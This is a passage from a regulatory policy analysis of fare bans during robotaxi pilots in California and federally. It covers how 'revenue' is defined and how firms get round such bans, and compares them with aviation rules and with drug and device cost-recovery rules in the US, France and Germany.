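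Zoox had to report any crash or injury within one business day. It had five days to report lesser problems, such as a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and unable to continue unaided. Each month it also had to list events that might signal trouble before anyone was hurt, including hard braking, lost connections and occasions when the driving system unexpectedly switched off or needed human help. It reported each vehicle's mileage so NHTSA could calculate how often these events occurred per mile, and it had to keep video for at least four months in case the agency asked for it.

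This is much closer to what a safety regulator needs than the CPUC's figures on waiting times and occupancy. The 50-vehicle limit is also well designed, because Zoox knew exactly what it had to hand over before it could grow. But NHTSA could have demanded all of this from a paid service too. Its leverage came from its power to refuse or withdraw the exemption, and the letter does not tie the reports to the fare ban.

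Free rides continued for nearly a year. Zoox told Funk that more than half a million people had ridden in its vehicles by the end of July 2026. Axios soon afterwards gave a figure of nearly a million riders, which may count repeat riders more than once. Meanwhile, Zoox had applied for a commercial exemption, and in March NHTSA (2026) asked the public to comment on the application. The agency granted the exemption on 30 July, allowing Zoox to charge fares within the annual cap of 2,500 vehicles (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

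To qualify for this exemption, the vehicle legally had to be at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Zoox needed relief from parts of eight standards, covering equipment such as windscreen wipers, mirrors, brakes and airbags. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was confident about the equipment, but told Carrier Management (2026) that the agency still wanted "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately." NHTSA therefore allowed Zoox to earn revenue while the agency was still checking how well the car drove itself.

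NHTSA manages that uncertainty with conditions that continue after Zoox starts charging. It will issue Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as the driving system matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. The federal sequence therefore bans fares for one year, then allows paid service under a cap and continuing supervision. The CPUC's deployment permit, by comparison, sets no general limit on fleet size.

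Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* gave 10 August as the earliest date for paid trips in Las Vegas, and Zoox began charging there that month. To charge riders in California, Zoox still needs a DMV deployment permit for the purpose-built vehicle, then a passenger safety plan, an advice letter and a vote at the CPUC.

The federal exemption ends on 31 July 2028, whatever California does. Suppose Zoox already had its DMV permit and filed with the CPUC on 1 January 2027. If the CPUC took eight months, as it did with Waymo, Zoox could charge for rides in California from September 2027, 11 months before it needed a new exemption. When a company needs permission from two regulators, a time limit set by one can shorten or eliminate the period of paid service that the other allows. Anyone drafting such a rule should start the time limit when the company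 can first charge, or let the agencies review applications at the same time.

Zoox received the CPUC's first drivered pilot permit in December 2018 and, nearly eight years later, still cannot charge passengers in California. Much of the delay is due to its decision to build a vehicle with no controls for a human driver. Cruise sought a federal exemption for a similar vehicle, the Origin, and never received one, according to InsideEVs.

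### The 2026 rule changes

The CPUC opened a new rulemaking in August 2025 to address what it called "many unresolved issues" in robotaxi service. It issued a proposed decision with its first set of changes in September 2026. The most important change for the revenue gate concerned airports. Existing rules allowed driverless rides at airports only with a deployment permit. The proposal would open airports to driverless pilots if the company had the airport's written consent, DMV approval for the roads involved and a safety plan covering airport risks. CPUC staff would then confirm that the paperwork was complete.

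*California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the commissioners approved the change 5–0 in December but dropped the CPUC's own approval step. The airport still has to agree. Companies with pilot permits, such as Zoox and the Chinese developer WeRide, can now offer free driverless rides at airports that consent, according to *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), an AI-generated article that dates the vote to 3 December. The article is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the September text, which did not change the fare ban.

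Airport trips are a large part of the taxi business, so a free service that includes them should resemble a paid one more closely than a free service limited to restaurants and landmarks. This partly addresses the objection that evidence from free rides does not carry over to paid ones. Including airport trips also makes the unpaid stage more expensive, since they tend to be long and the company earns nothing from them. San Francisco's taxi workers had asked for a moratorium on commercial robotaxi service at airports until the CPUC resolved the main issues in its rulemaking.

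Several other changes in the September proposal reduced the differences between pilots and deployment. Companies often need exemptions from rules that the CPUC wrote for ordinary hired cars, for example to use vehicles that a parent company owns. In a pilot, these exemptions had lasted 12 months and could be renewed once. The CPUC proposed to let them last as long as the permit if the facts did not change, partly because pilots often run longer than 24 months. This would save paperwork, but it would also remove one of the few points at which someone had to review a pilot that had run for years.

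The CPUC also proposed to publish the operating areas and conditions of driverless pilots, as it already did for driverless deployment. Tesla had objected that these details contain trade secrets, while cities and airports wanted to know where the cars would be. Staff could also restore a suspended permit in any of the four programmes once the DMV had restored its own and the company had shown it had fixed the problem. They could refer difficult cases to the commissioners.

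Some differences remain, such as how a company adds a new type of vehicle. In a driverless pilot, it would send staff an updated safety plan and wait for a notice of approval, which staff must issue once the documents are complete. In driverless deployment, it would have to file a Tier 2 advice letter, which the public can protest. The changes let a pilot company do more of what a deployment company does, with about the same paperwork, but without charging, so fares are becoming the main difference between the two.

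The CPUC also wrote in September that there was "limited data on the real-world implications" of purpose-built vehicles, and put off larger decisions about them. By then Zoox had carried hundreds of thousands of people free in such vehicles, many of them in San Francisco. The data may have seemed limited because the CPUC had closed the record for this decision in February, or because its reports do not cover the questions it now wants answered. Either way, Zoox's long period of unpaid service had not yet given the CPUC the evidence it felt it needed.

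### Arizona and Beijing

Arizona had no separate fare permit for autonomous vehicles. Waymo got an ordinary ride-hailing permit there in January 2018 and started charging passengers in the Phoenix suburbs that December, at first with safety drivers. California issued its first permit for free rides the same month. Waymo was collecting fares and feedback from passengers in Arizona while the CPUC was still deciding whether paid rides would produce better data. The comparison cannot show which state learned more about safety, because Waymo had already tested for years on Phoenix's wide, dry streets and would probably have started there under any fare rule.

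Beijing, like California, requires separate permission to charge fares. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered free robotaxi rides in the city from 2020. In November 2021 the authorities allowed Baidu and its competitor Pony.ai to charge in one suburban district, with no more than 100 vehicles and a safety operator in each. In July 2022 they let the two companies charge for rides with nobody in the driver's seat, as long as a supervisor sat in the front passenger seat. Beijing gave new permission to charge each time the human's role shrank, so the companies could earn revenue from a setup the city already knew while they tested the next one.

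## Defining revenue and closing the ways round the definition

Whether a fare ban puts any pressure on a firm depends on what the law counts as revenue. If only a fee paid by the rider counts, a firm could run a shuttle that is free to riders and charge their employer by the month. If any business benefit from carrying riders counts, including publicity, the firm could hardly test at all, since companies test products because they expect to gain from them.

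### How California used both readings

The DMV's rules allow a test vehicle to carry a member of the public only if the passenger pays no fee and the manufacturer receives no compensation. The second condition seems to cover money from anyone, but when the CPUC designed its pilots in 2018, the DMV's regulations did not define "compensation".

The CPUC had its own reason to interpret "compensation" broadly. Its authority depended on the term, since California law defines a charter-party carrier as someone who transports people by motor vehicle "for compensation". Cruise had argued in 2017 that test rides fell outside the CPUC's authority, partly because the DMV did not let companies provide them for compensation. If the CPUC had accepted this, a company could have given the public free rides without a CPUC permit.

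The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018) relied on a 1964 ruling, *Pioneer Skate Arena*. Under that ruling, free transport provided by a business is "for compensation" if the trip's sponsor gets a business benefit. The CPUC had repeated the principle in 2013, when it considered voluntary donations for ride-hailing trips. The 2018 decision applied it to robotaxis, whose operators could gain feedback and brand recognition from free rides.

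The 2018 text included a finding that companies offering free rides may receive economic benefits, and a warning that any company carrying passengers for compensation, "even if no fare is paid", would be in violation. Taken literally, this reasoning would have ended the pilots before they began. The warning makes sense only if it was aimed at companies without a permit.

The orders themselves bar only "monetary compensation" in the revised text that went to the commissioners on 31 May 2018, the day they authorised the pilots. The CPUC uses the same phrase in its current description of the programmes. It therefore used the wide reading to decide who needed a permit and a narrower one to decide what a permit holder could not do.

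The orders are still open to argument. Companies in the drivered pilot were told not to "accept" monetary compensation for rides, but those in the driverless pilot were told only not to "charge" it. A company that keeps an unrequested tip has accepted money without charging any. Neither order requires the money to come from the passenger, so both probably cover a sponsor's payment, but a company could argue that the CPUC's stated reasons concern fares. A similar rule should use "receive" and add "from any person".

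### Aircraft and rockets

Aviation law has a similar ban, interpreted broadly. The FAA issues experimental certificates for aircraft that have not met its full design standards, for purposes such as research and amateur building. Its regulations generally forbid carrying people or property in these aircraft "for compensation or hire". In 2004, Congress created experimental permits for reusable suborbital rockets and applied the same words to them. A company may fly under this permit to test a design, train a crew or show that it qualifies for a launch licence, but it needs the licence before it can sell seats. The rocket permit is a revenue gate much like California's pilot permit.

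Under the FAA's interpretation, a pilot can receive compensation without receiving money or making a profit. Its lawyers have counted as compensation free flying hours, which pilots need for more advanced certificates, and goodwill that may lead to later business. A passenger's share of the fuel bill also counts, so the rules include an exception that lets private pilots split certain costs with passengers. In 2015 a federal appeals court sided with the FAA against Flytenow, a website where private pilots offered seats to people who would share the expenses.

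A broad reading of revenue does less damage in aviation than it would for robotaxis, because engineers can test most of an aircraft without passengers, whereas a robotaxi company has to learn how passengers behave when there is no driver. But a broad reading can still cover activities that few people would consider commercial transport. In 2021, after winning a court case about paid lessons in a wartime fighter, the FAA told owners of experimental aircraft that they needed its permission to pay an instructor to teach them in their own planes. Congress exempted most of these lessons the following year.

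### Classifying seven arrangements

A drafter can also choose a definition between the two, one that counts money or anything else of value that the firm receives from another person in exchange for rides, advertising to riders or data about the rides. The table applies all three definitions to seven ways a robotaxi company might gain from a service.

| Arrangement | Narrow: a fee from the rider | Middle: value received in exchange | Wide: any business benefit |
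|---|---|---|---|
| The rider pays a fare | Revenue | Revenue | Revenue |
| The rider leaves a voluntary tip | Not revenue | Revenue | Revenue |
| A sponsor pays for the ride | Not revenue | Revenue | Revenue |
| An employer pays for a staff shuttle | Not revenue | Revenue | Revenue |
| The firm sells advertising in its cars | Not revenue | Revenue | Revenue |
| The firm sells data from its rides | Not revenue | Revenue | Revenue |
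| The firm's share price rises | Not revenue | Not revenue | Revenue |

Tips are the workaround that most resembles a fare. A driverless car has no driver to tip, so the money goes to the company. If the app suggests an amount, most riders will see it as a price. A regulator could treat only suggested tips as fees, but it would then have to judge the design of every payment screen. Banning all tips is simpler and costs the firm little.

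Sponsorship and employer contracts are the largest gaps in the narrow reading. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in an early note to employers about Waymo's service, said that some companies were already testing free rides to their stores. A shop that pays for such rides is buying transport for its customers, just as an employer with a shuttle contract is buying it for its staff. In the earlier illustration, the firm lost $2 million a month during the unpaid stage. A few contracts together worth that much would remove the loss, and the firm could then wait as long as it liked.

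Income from advertising on a screen inside the car should count as revenue because it rises with the number of rides, as fares do. The company's own logo on the door should not count, because nobody pays for it. A company must be free to use its ride data to improve its driving system, since that is the purpose of the test, but selling the data to an insurer or a mapping company should count because it brings in money as a fare does. The DMV already required companies testing without a driver to disclose whether they collected passengers' personal information and how they would use it, so a regulator could start looking for data sales in those disclosures.

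A higher share price may be worth more to a company than all the other benefits of an unpaid stage together. AutoGuide's *Tesla's "Robotaxi" Service Is Causing Confusion In California* describes robotaxi promises as central to Tesla's $1 trillion valuation and to the pay package proposed for its chief executive, Elon Musk. A higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money, which relieves the pressure of an unpaid stage. But no regulator could separate the effect of a free ride in San Francisco from everything else that moves a share price. Counting a rise in share price as revenue would also bar any listed company whose tests went well.

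The main argument against a wide definition of revenue is that it would also cover feedback and publicity. If every business benefit counted as revenue, only a university or a charity could run a public test, and neither is likely to build the product. A regulator could avoid this by promising to enforce the ban only in serious cases, but companies would then have to guess which benefits it would tolerate, and that would favour those with the best lawyers.

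It is better to use two definitions in one rule, as California does. A regulator can require an operating permit, insurance and reports from anyone who carries the public for any business benefit, and separately forbid permit holders from receiving payment. For the ban on payment, the middle definition is best because a firm can check its own contracts against it.

A rule could define revenue as anything of value that the operator or an affiliate receives from anyone else in exchange for carrying passengers, advertising to them or supplying data about the rides. It should then exclude general funding from the operator's owners, the operator's own use of test results, and changes in the operator's reputation or share price.

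### Relabelling the product: Tesla in the Bay Area

A firm can also avoid the gate by arguing that the gate does not cover its kind of product. Tesla charges for rides in the Bay Area in cars that do much of their own driving, but California treats the service as an ordinary hired car with a driver.

Tesla applied for a charter-party carrier permit in November 2024, according to InsideEVs. At first the permit allowed it to carry only employees, with human drivers. In July 2025 Tesla told the CPUC that it would add employees' friends and families and selected members of the public. It launched the service on 31 July without saying whether the cars would use its self-driving technology, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The DMV said Tesla's testing permit did not cover commercial passenger service, according to San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area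 Has Human Driver*.

The cars use FSD (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches. California requires no autonomous vehicle permit for this, because the driver is supposed to be in control at all times (The Star, *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area*, 2025). Engineers class the system as Level 2 on a scale of driving automation, and California's definition of an autonomous vehicle starts at Level 3.

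In comments to the CPUC, Tesla (2025) said it had completed more than 40,000 rides in California, almost all of which had used FSD (Supervised) at some point. It had reported three incidents to federal regulators and blamed none on the system. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist, and in the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind. Tesla argued that many carmakers sell Level 2 systems, that any driver may use one, and that restricting them only in hired cars would deprive passengers of a safety benefit.

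This is a reasonable account of the law, and the incident record is encouraging. But a trained driver supervised each ride, so the record cannot show how the software would perform alone.

Critics object mainly to the lack of public evidence. A senior CPUC official confirmed that Tesla is exempt from the reporting rules for autonomous vehicles, according to Electrek (2026), which called the service a regulatory blind spot. Waymo and Zoox must file those reports. Waymo (2026) asked the CPUC to require companies to get each rider's consent before a Level 2 trip, and to bar them from calling such a service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Waymo competes with Tesla and would gain from both rules.

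Tesla (2026) replied that it already tells customers about the system when they sign up, and that its drivers should respect a request to drive manually. It opposed compulsory consent because the driver has to decide when to use the system. It also argued that existing laws against misleading advertising make a rule on names unnecessary. Lyft agreed with Tesla that Level 2 cars should stay outside the autonomous vehicle programmes.

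Under the DMV's 2018 regulations, an autonomous test vehicle can perform the driving task but needs a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously. Passengers in a drivered pilot car and in a Tesla may therefore both see a trained employee watching software drive, but only the Tesla passenger pays. The legal difference between the two cars is what their software is capable of, which outsiders cannot easily check.

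Tesla may be describing its system accurately. If the software still needs constant human attention, Level 2 is the right label, and selling rides with a responsible driver is not evasion. But Tesla has run an autonomous service in Austin since June 2025, and the more closely its California software resembles the Austin version, the more its paid rides in California look like testing for a driverless service.

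In March 2026, EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reported that Tesla had not applied for any of the CPUC's four autonomous vehicle permits. As of early December, Tesla still held none of them and was operating under its charter permit, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on Sina Finance. The article also says that Tesla has had permission to serve San José's airport since October 2025. The CPUC asked companies about Level 2 services in January, but its September proposal did not address them.

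A regulator can recognise relabelling when a firm describes the same technology as assistance in one place and as autonomous in another, or uses it for nearly every paid trip. The simplest remedy is to make reporting depend on how the firm uses the technology. A company that both develops the driving software and sells rides in cars using it would report its miles, collisions and driver interventions, whatever level of automation it claims. A ride-hailing driver whose own car has lane-keeping would not have to report.

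Extending the fare ban to these services is harder to justify, because the human driver reduces the risk and passengers are buying a service that was already legal. A regulator could extend the ban only to firms that also run substantially the same software without a driver elsewhere. Applying that test would require access to the software's version history, and firms would have a reason to keep the two versions slightly different.

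### Moving to a place without a gate

A firm can also sell rides in another state. In August 2026, Nevada's transport regulator approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to sell rides in fully autonomous vehicles around Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) gives Tesla's limit as 5,000 vehicles in the first 12 months, and the other two companies' as 1,000 each. Tesla had permission to charge for autonomous rides in Nevada though it had not entered California's unpaid stage.

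Companies have argued against regulation by raising the possibility of leaving. Lyft did so against the fare ban, and Tesla warned in 2025 that restricting Level 2 systems might send investment to other markets. These warnings are hard to test, because a company may launch in Las Vegas for reasons unrelated to California's rules, such as the city's many tourists.

A clearer sign is a firm that expands paid service elsewhere while its free service at home stalls, or that never applies at home even though it considers its product ready. The regulator cannot make the firm stay, but it can require every applicant to submit its full record from elsewhere, including crashes and suspended permits. It could also give credit for miles driven in similar conditions, so that a firm returning from Nevada would need to supply only the evidence it could not gather in Las Vegas, such as driving on San Francisco's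 hills.

This would let California learn from paid service in Nevada while people in Las Vegas bore the early risk. A national gate prevents this within one country. Zoox, for example, could not avoid the federal fare ban by moving from San Francisco to Las Vegas.

### Using free rides to win customers

A firm with enough money may treat the unpaid stage as a long promotion. Suppose a free ride costs the firm $20, and one rider in ten later becomes a customer worth $300 in profit. Every ten free rides then cost $200 and bring in $300 later, a gain of $100. The firm would want to give away as many rides as possible, and a rival without a rich parent company could not match it.

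Free service also puts pressure on companies that have already passed the gate, which must compete with a price of zero. So far there is little sign of this in California. Waymo told the CPUC in January 2026 that it was providing tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in the state. Zoox was offering free trips in San Francisco at the time, but its service was much smaller, so this does not show how a large free fleet would affect paid services.

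Riders can keep several apps on their phones, so their habits are fairly easy to break. Exclusive agreements with hotels, stadiums or airports would last longer. A regulator should therefore watch for such agreements, for ride credits that customers can spend once fares begin, and for a free fleet that keeps growing after the regulator has the evidence it asked for.

The most direct answer is to cap free vehicles or rides at the number needed to collect the evidence, as NHTSA did when it first limited Zoox to 50 vehicles. The regulator can also ban exclusive agreements and advance credits during the unpaid stage. Making every company wait until a common date before charging would protect slower rivals too, but it would punish the company that proved its safety first and give companies less reason to prove it early.

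### Being paid by someone other than the user

The middle definition already counts payments from sponsors, employers and advertisers, so the remaining problem is finding those payments. A contract may describe the money as a research grant or a marketing partnership, so the regulator should look at what determines the amount. If the payment rises with the number of rides, vehicles or hours of service, the firm is selling transport. A service area drawn around one company's offices or shops is a reason to ask for any contract with that company.

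Whether Zoox's partnerships with restaurants produce revenue depends on their terms. If Zoox only chooses popular destinations, it receives publicity, which the middle definition allows. If a restaurant paid for each diner Zoox delivered, the payment would be revenue. Free meals for Zoox's staff in exchange for rides would count too, because the definition covers anything of value.

Firms should have to disclose all of these agreements when they apply for an operating permit, and again whenever they sign a new agreement. The regulator also needs access to the accounts of related companies, since a sponsor could pay the parent instead of the subsidiary that runs the cars. California law already lets the CPUC inspect the records of people who control a carrier or are affiliated with it.

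Payments within a corporate group are the hardest to police. If Amazon hired Zoox to carry Amazon's employees, a regulator could count the fee as revenue. But Amazon could then cancel the contract and increase its general funding of Zoox by the same amount, which no workable definition would forbid.

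## Allowing cost recovery without profit: drugs supplied before approval

Before the FDA approves a drug, a company may charge for it only to recover costs, whether it supplies the drug in a clinical trial or through expanded access. To qualify for expanded access, a patient must have a serious or life-threatening disease, have no satisfactory alternative and be unable to join a trial. The FDA must also decide that the possible benefit justifies the risk, according to the law firm AGG's *Let It Grow*, and the company must agree to supply the drug. An expanded access programme may cover one patient, an intermediate-size group, or a large population under what the FDA calls a treatment IND or treatment protocol.

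A robotaxi ride serves a passenger and produces evidence at the same time. Drug law mostly separates these functions, using trials to produce evidence and expanded access to treat patients. An expanded access programme can therefore weaken the evidence by drawing patients away from trials. The rules on charging are designed largely to prevent this.

### Getting permission to charge

The current rule, 21 CFR 312.8, dates from the FDA's *Charging for Investigational Drugs Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2009). The *sponsor*, the person or organisation responsible for the investigation, needs the FDA's written permission before charging anyone. The sponsor is usually the manufacturer but can be a doctor, who must then request the permission.

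Under the previous rule, from 1987, the sponsor of a large treatment programme could start charging 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency objected. The FDA ended this in 2009 because it wanted to check the price and the effect on the drug's development before any patient paid.

In a clinical trial, the FDA presumes that the sponsor will pay for its own drug, as an ordinary cost of doing business. To charge participants, the sponsor has to show that:

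- the drug could offer a significant advantage over existing products;
- the trial's data are essential for approval, or for an important change to an approved drug's label;
- it could not run the trial without charging, because the drug is extraordinarily expensive for it to supply.

The FDA first proposed to judge the cost without considering how rich the sponsor was. Companies objected that a cost which is trivial for a large manufacturer can stop a small one, and the FDA changed the test to take the sponsor's resources into account. But it refused to accept a lack of investors as a sufficient reason by itself. (One reply in the 2009 document says the FDA had dropped the cost test altogether, but the regulation still contains it.)

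Charging can also spoil a placebo-controlled trial. If only the patients who get the drug receive a bill, everyone knows who is taking the placebo. The FDA's 2024 guidance acknowledges this problem but only suggests that the sponsor consult the agency about it.

The requirements for charging are looser for expanded access, where a company does not have to show that the cost is extraordinary. The FDA reasoned that these programmes mainly benefit patients and are not a normal part of developing a drug, so a company that had to pay for one might refuse to provide it.

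### Protecting the trial

To charge for expanded access, a sponsor has to give "reasonable assurance" that charging will not interfere with developing the drug for approval. For a large treatment programme, this must include evidence that any ongoing trials needed for approval have enrolled enough patients to finish as planned. The sponsor also has to show adequate progress towards approval, for example by applying for it, and list the milestones it plans to reach in the next year.

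A patient who can get the drug directly has little reason to enter a trial and risk a placebo. Charging adds to the risk that trials won't find enough participants, because a company that recovers its costs can afford to treat many more people outside them. Some commenters also feared that rich patients would buy the drug while poor ones had to join trials for a chance of getting it. The FDA replied that, under the enrolment requirement, the trial would in most cases already have most of its participants before a large paid programme began.

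One commenter wanted a stricter test, requiring a sponsor to explain any enrolment shortfall of more than 5% against its forecast. The FDA refused because enrolment forecasts are too crude for a 5% difference to mean much. It expected interference to show up as a marked drop in enrolment when the programme started.

The FDA was probably right about 5%, but it could have set a wider margin, which would have let companies know whether their progress was adequate. Instead, the agency compares a company's progress with the milestones the company gave. This adapts the standard to each drug, though it also gives companies a reason to choose easy milestones.

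Sponsors of smaller programmes need only give the general assurance. The FDA thought that these programmes were less likely to draw many patients away from a trial, and that their circumstances varied too much for a standard list of evidence.

Permission to charge in a trial normally lasts as long as the trial. For expanded access it lasts a year at most, and the sponsor must meet all the requirements again to renew it. One commenter called the time limit unnecessary, since the FDA can withdraw permission whenever the sponsor stops meeting the conditions. The FDA answered that it could not get the necessary information independently, so having the sponsor supply it every year was more efficient.

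That argument also applies to other revenue gates. A regulator that relies on withdrawing permission has to notice a problem first, whereas a firm whose permission expires has to show that it is still making progress to renew it. California's robotaxi pilots have no comparable test.

The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026) also forbids a sponsor to test-market an unapproved drug or unduly prolong an investigation once the results appear sufficient to support an application for approval. The second ban targets firms that are content to stay in the early stage.

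### Calculating the charge

A sponsor can recover only its *direct costs*, those it incurs specifically to supply the drug for the permitted use, such as ingredients, labour, shipping and storage. It cannot recover the cost of research and development, or of a factory built mainly for later commercial sales. In intermediate-size and large programmes, it can also recover the costs of monitoring, administration and reporting to the FDA.

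The 1987 rule had allowed companies to recover research and development costs, and some interpreted it very broadly. The FDA narrowed it partly because the few patients in a trial could not contribute meaningfully to the cost of developing a drug, and asking them to do so would amount to selling the drug before approval. The agency would also have needed financial experts to divide up overheads, which it expected to come to very small sums per patient.

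A small biotechnology company, a venture capital firm and a state health agency objected that the change would make expensive treatments harder to develop. The FDA replied that companies developing drugs for rare diseases could instead seek tax credits, grants and seven years of exclusive sales.

An independent certified public accountant must review and approve the sponsor's calculation, because the FDA admitted it might lack the expertise to check the figures. The FDA estimated that a request would take 48 hours to prepare and cost about $2,610. Justifying the price would take four-fifths of that time, leaving about ten hours for everything else, including the evidence that charging will not interfere with the drug's development.

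The FDA's 2024 guidance changed its 2016 advice in two main ways. A sponsor that passes on only what a supplier charged it can now submit the invoice instead of an accountant's statement. This saves work, but an invoice shows only what the sponsor paid, which may be more than the drug cost to make. The sponsor of a larger programme can also spread high first-year costs over the programme's expected life, so that the first patients do not pay far more than later ones.

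Suppose a company treats 100 new patients a year for three years, and each patient's treatment lasts one year. Making and shipping the drug costs $6,000 per patient. In the first year, the company also spends $600,000 setting up production for the programme and $300,000 setting up its administration. Monitoring and reporting cost $240,000 a year.

| | First-year patients | Later patients | Every patient, if costs are spread |
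|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and shipping | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Setting up production | $6,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Setting up administration | $3,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Monitoring and reporting | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| **Charge per patient** | **$17,400** | **$8,400** | **$11,400** |

If the drug later goes on sale at $150,000 a year, the spread charge is less than 8% of the launch price. The company collects $3.4 million from its 300 patients and makes no profit, whereas at the launch price it would collect $45 million, so it still has a strong reason to seek approval. If it could also recover $200 million in research spending from the same 300 patients, each would owe another $667,000.

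In the earlier illustration, if users covered the operating losses, even the firm with only $15 million in cash could afford to finish. But finishing a month early would no longer save it $2 million, so it would have less reason to finish quickly. A regulator that allows cost recovery therefore needs deadlines and progress checks more than one that bans charging does.

The guidance still allows some profit. A sponsor of a larger programme may pay another company to run it and pass on the whole fee to patients, including that company's profit. The two companies may be related, and the FDA only recommends that the sponsor tell patients about the relationship. A stricter rule would exclude an affiliate's profit.

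The other loophole is that the rule covers the drug but not the care around it, so a clinic needs no permission to charge for nursing, infusion equipment, laboratory tests or scans. A clinic can therefore profit from treating patients with an unapproved drug even if it supplies the drug at cost or free.

### How often sponsors charge

Between 1997 and 2005 the FDA received about 23 requests a year to charge for drugs before approval, equal to 1.1% of all applications to investigate a drug. The rate differed greatly between small and large programmes.

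| Type of submission | Submissions a year | Requests to charge a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient or emergency | 659 | 5.9 | 0.9% |
| Large treatment programme | 4.6 | 1.1 | 24% |
| Other, including intermediate-size groups and trials | 55 | 15.6 | 28% |

Sponsors rarely asked to charge when supplying a single patient, but they did so for about a quarter of the larger programmes. One would expect this if companies can absorb the cost of supplying one patient but not hundreds.

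The FDA estimated that these requests affected between 272 and 12,566 patients a year. The range is wide because the FDA had no count of patients and multiplied the number of requests by assumed programme sizes. Almost all of the upper figure comes from assuming that a large treatment programme could have 10,000 patients.

More recently, the FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) put the number of requests at about 55 a year. This figure is weak evidence that charging has become more common, because it is an estimate of paperwork and the FDA carried over most of the notice's figures from earlier notices. None of these figures includes how often the FDA refused a request or withdrew permission, so they cannot show whether the condition on interference has protected any trials.

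### Removing the regulator: the Right to Try Act

In May 2018 the U.S. Congress created another route to unapproved drugs with the *Right to Try Act of 2017*. The act covers patients with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot take part in a trial. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial and still be in active development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. The patient's doctor and the company can then agree on treatment without FDA permission.

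The Act keeps the rule that a company can recover its direct costs but cannot make a profit. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigned for these laws, describes the same restriction in its *2.0 FAQ and Bill* (2025). But the company does not need the FDA's permission to charge, so it does not have to show that charging would not harm its trials.

Few companies have used the Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for 2018 to 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. It does not give the number of patients, although the FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires companies to report it. President Trump has claimed that the law saved thousands of lives, but *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this.

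Expanded access is much more common than Right to Try. From fiscal year 2019 to 2023, the FDA approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests for expanded access, or 99%. In a survey of 238 community cancer doctors that FactCheck.org cites, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try.

The FDA was therefore not the main obstacle to treatment. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse access. Alison Bateman-House, who studies the subject at New York University, said that a company hoping for the FDA's approval has little incentive to bypass the agency. The FDA may also know of safety problems from confidential data on other patients. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who supported the law, now thinks it failed, though he credits it with making expanded access better known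 and easier to apply for.

The Act also limits how the FDA can use the results of these treatments when it reviews a drug. By the end of 2024 the agency had not used results from any Right to Try drug in a review. The Act is a poor model for a revenue gate because it lets the public use a product early without requiring the firm to learn anything from that use.

### Counting research as a cost: humanitarian devices

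American law defines costs much more generously for some medical devices. A *humanitarian use device* treats or diagnoses a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. The manufacturer must show that the device is reasonably safe and that its probable benefit outweighs its risks, but need not prove that it works. In return, the law generally forbids the manufacturer to profit from the device.

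Under the device rule, the price may cover research and development as well as manufacture and distribution. If the price is above $250, the company must submit an accountant's report or a signed statement from a responsible person in the company. A company that spent $20 million developing a device for 1,000 patients could add $20,000 to the price for each patient and still make no profit in the legal sense, whereas the drug rule would not let it add any of that development cost.

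Letting a firm recover research costs can make sense for a device that treats a very rare condition, because the device may never reach a larger market. A firm that expects full approval can recover its research costs afterwards, and letting it do so earlier would weaken its reason to finish the approval process.

Even with this generous definition, Congress wanted to encourage more companies to develop humanitarian devices. In 2007 it allowed companies to profit from such devices for children, up to an annual limit on the number of devices, and in 2012 it extended this to devices for some conditions that affect only adults. This suggests that covering costs may not attract a company when no larger reward follows.

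### Free supply in Germany and paid supply in France

Germany requires companies to supply drugs free in its compassionate use programmes, which are for groups of patients who have a life-threatening or severely disabling disease and no satisfactory approved treatment. The drug must be in clinical trials or awaiting approval. This is the strictest form of revenue gate, since the company cannot charge, even to recover its costs, until the drug is approved.

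In France, a company can charge for early access to a drug at a price it sets, and public health insurance pays. The current scheme dates from July 2021. The company must commit to applying for approval within two years, collect data on the patients, and pay for that work. It also pays the state a yearly rebate, which rises if the company misses its deadlines for applying. Once the company and the state agree on a permanent price, the company repays any excess.

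Under the previous French scheme, Gilead's hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir cost €56,000 for a 12-week course during early access. In November 2014 the government negotiated a price of €41,000, and Gilead had to repay the difference. Until it did, the health service had advanced €15,000 per course. If a company goes bankrupt before repaying such an advance, the health service may never recover the money.

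Tens of thousands of patients have received drugs through French early access since 2021, but this does not prove that payment is the reason. Germany has often let companies sell drugs soon after European approval, at a price they choose for the first months, so German patients may need an early scheme less. The two countries also negotiate prices differently, and companies launch different drugs first in each.

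The French scheme gives a company the most reason to supply a drug early, and it requires data in return for the money the state pays. The usefulness of that data is less certain because the patients have no comparison group. The scheme also relies on a public insurer that can pay first and recover the money later. A robotaxi regulator could copy this only by holding part of each fare until the company had produced its evidence, since it could hardly trace and refund every passenger.

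### When patients pay for research that leads nowhere

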